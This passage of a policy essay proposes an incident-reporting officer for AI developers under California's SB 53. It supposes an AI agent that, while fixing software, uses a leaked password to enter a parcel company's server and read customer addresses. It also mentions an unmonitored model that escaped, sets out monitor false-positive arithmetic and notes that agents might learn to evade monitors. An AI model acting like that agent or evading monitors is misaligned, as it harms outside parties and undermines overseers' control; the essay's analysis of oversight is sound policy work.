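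Stopping a single agent costs a company little money, so the officer should be able to order it herself. Engineers should save the agent's logs and working files first, because shutting it down could erase them. Stopping a large training run is far more expensive, and a law that required this after every report would give companies a strong reason not to report. But long pauses are possible. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and put its largest run on hold when it concluded in August that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. A sensible rule would let the officer stop the system involved for a few days and leave longer or wider stops to the board, or to the state in an emergency.

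### An agent logs in to the wrong server

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 an engineer at a large Californian developer is reading the logs from a test of an AI agent. The agent was told to fix a fault in some delivery software. It found a password in a public code file, used it to log in to a parcel company's server, read a file of customer addresses and logged out. It didn't try to hide this, and nobody was injured.

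SB 53 as it stands does not require the developer to report the login. The login caused no injury and no damage on a catastrophic scale, so it could be reportable only if the agent had deceived the developer, and the agent hid nothing.

The company could report anyway, but it would have to explain on the state's form why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and it doesn't qualify. The engineer may not be a covered employee. Even if she is, the law's internal channel covers violations of the Act and substantial dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, and a file of addresses hardly poses such a danger. She will probably tell her manager, who will block the password and continue the test, and SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the parcel company.

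OpenAI's amendment would help because it would have required the developer to monitor the test for conduct like the agent's login. The agent got past another company's security and read confidential information, which fits the amendment's wording.

Suppose the law requires an officer to report any suspicion that a model has entered an outside system without permission. The engineer makes an internal report at 10 a.m. on Monday, and the officer has until 10 a.m. on Thursday. She has the logs copied that morning and cuts off the agent's internet access. On Tuesday she checks whether the parcel company had agreed to take part in the test. A signed agreement, like the café owner's papers for his Spanish flat, would have let her write down the reason and close the case, but she finds none.

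On Wednesday she sends the authority a one-page report listing the model version, the login time, the file the model read and the safeguards that were running. She adds that she doesn't yet know whether other agents used the same password. The developer tells the parcel company the same day, so it can change the password and check what else has happened on its server.

The report's value depends on what else the authority has received. If another developer has reported an agent that used a password from the same code file, an official can connect the cases and get the file taken down. Otherwise, the official has spent half an hour on one leaked password. Most reports under such a law would probably be isolated cases like this. They would still be worth having if officers filtered them first, because an official who sees only injuries and catastrophes cannot spot a pattern before the harm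 occurs.

### When the officer is too slow or too weak

If a single officer falls ill, resigns or falls behind, every report in the company has to wait. She needs a deputy with the same powers, as drug companies' safety officers have. A deadline that starts when the internal report arrives also makes it risky for the company to leave her short of staff.

It is harder to stop executives from overruling the officer. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, which may be reasonable for releases, since they also involve commercial questions. Whether to tell the authority about an incident is a narrower question, and the officer could decide it alone. A chief executive who disagreed could attach his objections to her report. Unlike Anthropic's officer, she should not also approve releases, because she might then have to report that a model she had approved was dangerous.

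None of this makes her fully independent. The company can still dismiss her, and it may pay her partly in shares that lose value after a damaging report. A law could require the board to approve her dismissal and explain it to the state. But Thomas Haider had the final say on closing MoneyGram's outlets and still gave way to the sales department. Personal liability might make an officer more willing to resist such pressure, though nobody has shown that it improves reports.

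### More alerts than anyone can read

Automated monitors could flag more sessions than the officer can review. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and ten of them involve conduct she would want to know about. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, which is about 1,000 sessions. A second model then reviews the flags and discards 95% of the false ones and, by mistake, one of the nine real ones. That leaves the officer with about 50 false flags and eight real ones each day.

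| Sessions in one day | Number | Real problems among them |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 1,009 | 9 |
| Kept by the second model | 58 | 8 |
| Thrown out by the second model | 951 | 1 |

At ten minutes each, the 1,009 flags would take people 168 hours to read every day. The 58 that remain would take less than ten hours, and about one in seven of them is real. The officer's staff could also read a random 50 of the discarded flags each day, which would take about eight more hours. They would find a real problem among these about once every 19 days, often enough for the officer to judge over several months whether the second model was discarding too much. Two or three people could do all this reading, and the officer would see only what they passed on to her.

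The numbers are invented, and real monitors may perform much worse. A clever agent might also learn what the monitor looks for. But the calculation suggests that a company could manage the number of alerts if it pays for a few reviewers and keeps checking the filter.

If the reporting deadline ran from the moment each flag was raised, the officer would have to clear three thousand cases every 72 hours or so. If it ran only from when a person read the flag, the company could delay a report by leaving flags unread. As a compromise, the deadline could start when a reviewer passes a flag to the officer, with reviewers required to open the most serious flags within a day. The officer should regularly tell the board how many of those serious flags were not opened in time.

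The one real problem a day that the monitor misses is more worrying. It lies among 999,000 ordinary sessions, and no sample small enough to review would find it. A monitor may also not be running at all. OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped, according to The Next Web. It now requires new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. Even at a company with good software, an officer therefore depends on engineers and outsiders to tell her what the software has missed.

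### A way round the officer

Some engineers will not trust the officer, sometimes with good reason. A British clerk can meet her duty to report by going directly to the NCA instead. Employees of AI companies also need the option of reporting to a body outside the company.

California's SB 53 gives some reporting officers partial protection against retaliation. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority if she has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. If she sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

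The list of authorities in that section omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. An engineer could still report through the public portal on the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page, but she would have to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report violations of the law, so it may not help her if she reports a near miss in which no one broke the law. Legislators could fix this by adding the office to the list, protecting every employee and contractor, and requiring the office to read their reports.

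Managers may object, correctly, that some staff would go over the officer's head with complaints they only half understand. The office could resolve most of these quickly by asking the officer for her record of the case. If the record shows that she checked the right things and had a good reason for her decision, the office can close the complaint the same day. If she has no record, either nobody told her or she ignored the warning, and the office should find out which.
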